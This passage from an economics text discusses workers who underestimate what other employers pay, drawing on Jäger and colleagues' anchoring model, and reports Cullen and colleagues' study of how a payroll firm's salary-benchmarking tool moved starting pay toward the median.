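Information about pay elsewhere had almost no effect on the pay cut that workers said would make them quit. This result fits bargaining theory less well, because someone who learns that other jobs pay more should quit over a smaller cut, since the wage at which they are indifferent between staying and leaving has risen. The experiment measured intentions only minutes after people saw the figures, so it doesn't show whether anyone left or got a raise.

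Jäger and colleagues use a simple model to work out what anchoring could mean for low-paid jobs. Some workers can find out for free which firms pay most, while others face a search cost *c*. The second group believe that the best available wage is a weighted average of their own wage, with weight γ, and the true best wage. They therefore see only a fraction 1 − γ of what they could gain by moving. A firm can keep them as long as its wage is no more than

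*c*/(1 − γ)

below the best wage. With accurate beliefs, a search cost worth €20 a month allows a firm to pay €20 less than its best-paying rivals. If γ is 0.9, roughly what the survey suggests, it can pay €200 less. Some firms then choose to pay low wages, losing their informed workers but keeping the rest.

From the experiment, Jäger and colleagues estimate that correcting a 10-point error would increase quits from low-wage firms by about 11% and shrink those firms by about a tenth. In an earlier working paper, they inferred that at least 10% of jobs, mostly in low-wage firms, would not be viable if workers had correct beliefs. That estimate depends on the model as well as the survey answers, and in the published article they leave the overall importance of anchoring to future research.

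### How closely this resembles a self-confirming equilibrium

Low-paid workers who underestimate the market resemble the candidate in Example 2 who accepts 0.8. As long as they stay, they never find out what they would have earned elsewhere.

But a self-confirming equilibrium requires people to be right about whatever they observe, and some of these workers' mistakes are about things they could have noticed. When asked how pay typically changes for coworkers who move to another employer, they again gave answers much too close to zero. Workers who had joined their firm fairly recently also anchored on their current wage, though their job search should have taught them something about the market. Jäger and colleagues suggest that privacy about pay may be one reason such mistakes last.

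The direction of causation may also differ. In Fish and Stark's game, the belief determines the wage, whereas in Jäger and colleagues' model, the wage shapes the belief. A firm that pays less therefore also makes its workers more pessimistic about other jobs in the latter model. The model assumes that firms know about this mistake and take advantage of it, but the survey did not test whether they do.

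### Firms that could look up the market figure

Many employers are also unsure what the market pays. In Caldwell and colleagues' survey of personnel managers, 69% said that the people who set pay at their firm had only general information about market wages and did not know what particular competitors paid. Firms often buy information about market wages or find it online, a practice called salary benchmarking. *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) reports an American survey of personnel staff involved in setting pay, about 88% of whom used benchmarks.

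Cullen and colleagues also studied what happened when the largest payroll company in the United States introduced an online benchmarking tool. A firm could enter a job title and see the median salary for it, calculated from the company's payroll records. The payroll company, a third party, thus gave firms a market figure, much as the market does in Fish and Stark's game. But the median was what other firms typically paid, which may differ from what a particular candidate could get or what a replacement would cost.

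The study compares 586 firms that gained access to the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not. It covers people hired between January 2017 and March 2020. For each new hire, Cullen and colleagues measured how far the starting salary was from the median that the firm saw or could have seen.

| Positions | Average gap from the median before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Firm had access and looked up the position | 19.8% | 14.9% |
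| Firm had access but did not look it up | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| Firm never had access | 21.1% | 21.9% |

The gap fell by a quarter for positions that firms looked up and rose slightly for the others. Firms that would have paid more than the median lowered their offers, and those that would have paid less raised them. The share of salaries within 2.5% of the median rose from 11.6% to 22.1%.

Firms chose which positions to look up, and may have chosen those whose pay they already planned to change. However, the gap was stable before firms gained access and fell in the following quarter. The payroll company's sales staff had also approached firms in a largely arbitrary order. It is less clear why firms moved towards the median in particular. The tool displayed it more prominently than any other figure, so some users may have taken it as a recommendation.

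Average pay across all the positions that firms looked up did not change significantly. The gains went mainly to new hires in low-skill jobs, such as bank tellers and receptionists, whose average pay rose by 5.0% or 6.7%, depending on the comparison group. Workers whom firms would otherwise have paid above the median were paid less. The gap between salaries and the median also shrank more in low-skill jobs, by 40% compared with about 15% in high-skill jobs, where firms may rely more on candidates' expectations and rival offers.

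The one-offer game does not easily explain the rise in low-skill pay, because in that game a firm has no reason to raise an offer that candidates already accept. But real employees can leave later, so firms may have raised pay to keep them. New hires in low-skill jobs became nearly 7 percentage points more likely to still be at the firm a year later, although this estimate is statistically significant with only one of the two comparison groups. Some firms may also have struggled to fill jobs at their old pay, but the study's data cannot show this because they do not include rejected offers.

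Only employers could see the tool, and only some of them had it. Cullen and colleagues model what would happen if every firm knew the benchmark. Firms in the model compete for a limited number of workers without knowing what their rivals will offer. Some can hire at low wages because rivals underestimate how strong demand for workers is. Once all firms know the benchmark, this advantage disappears and average wages rise. American competition authorities have been more concerned that sharing pay data could weaken competition, and in 2023 they withdrew guidance that had protected some forms of sharing from legal challenge.
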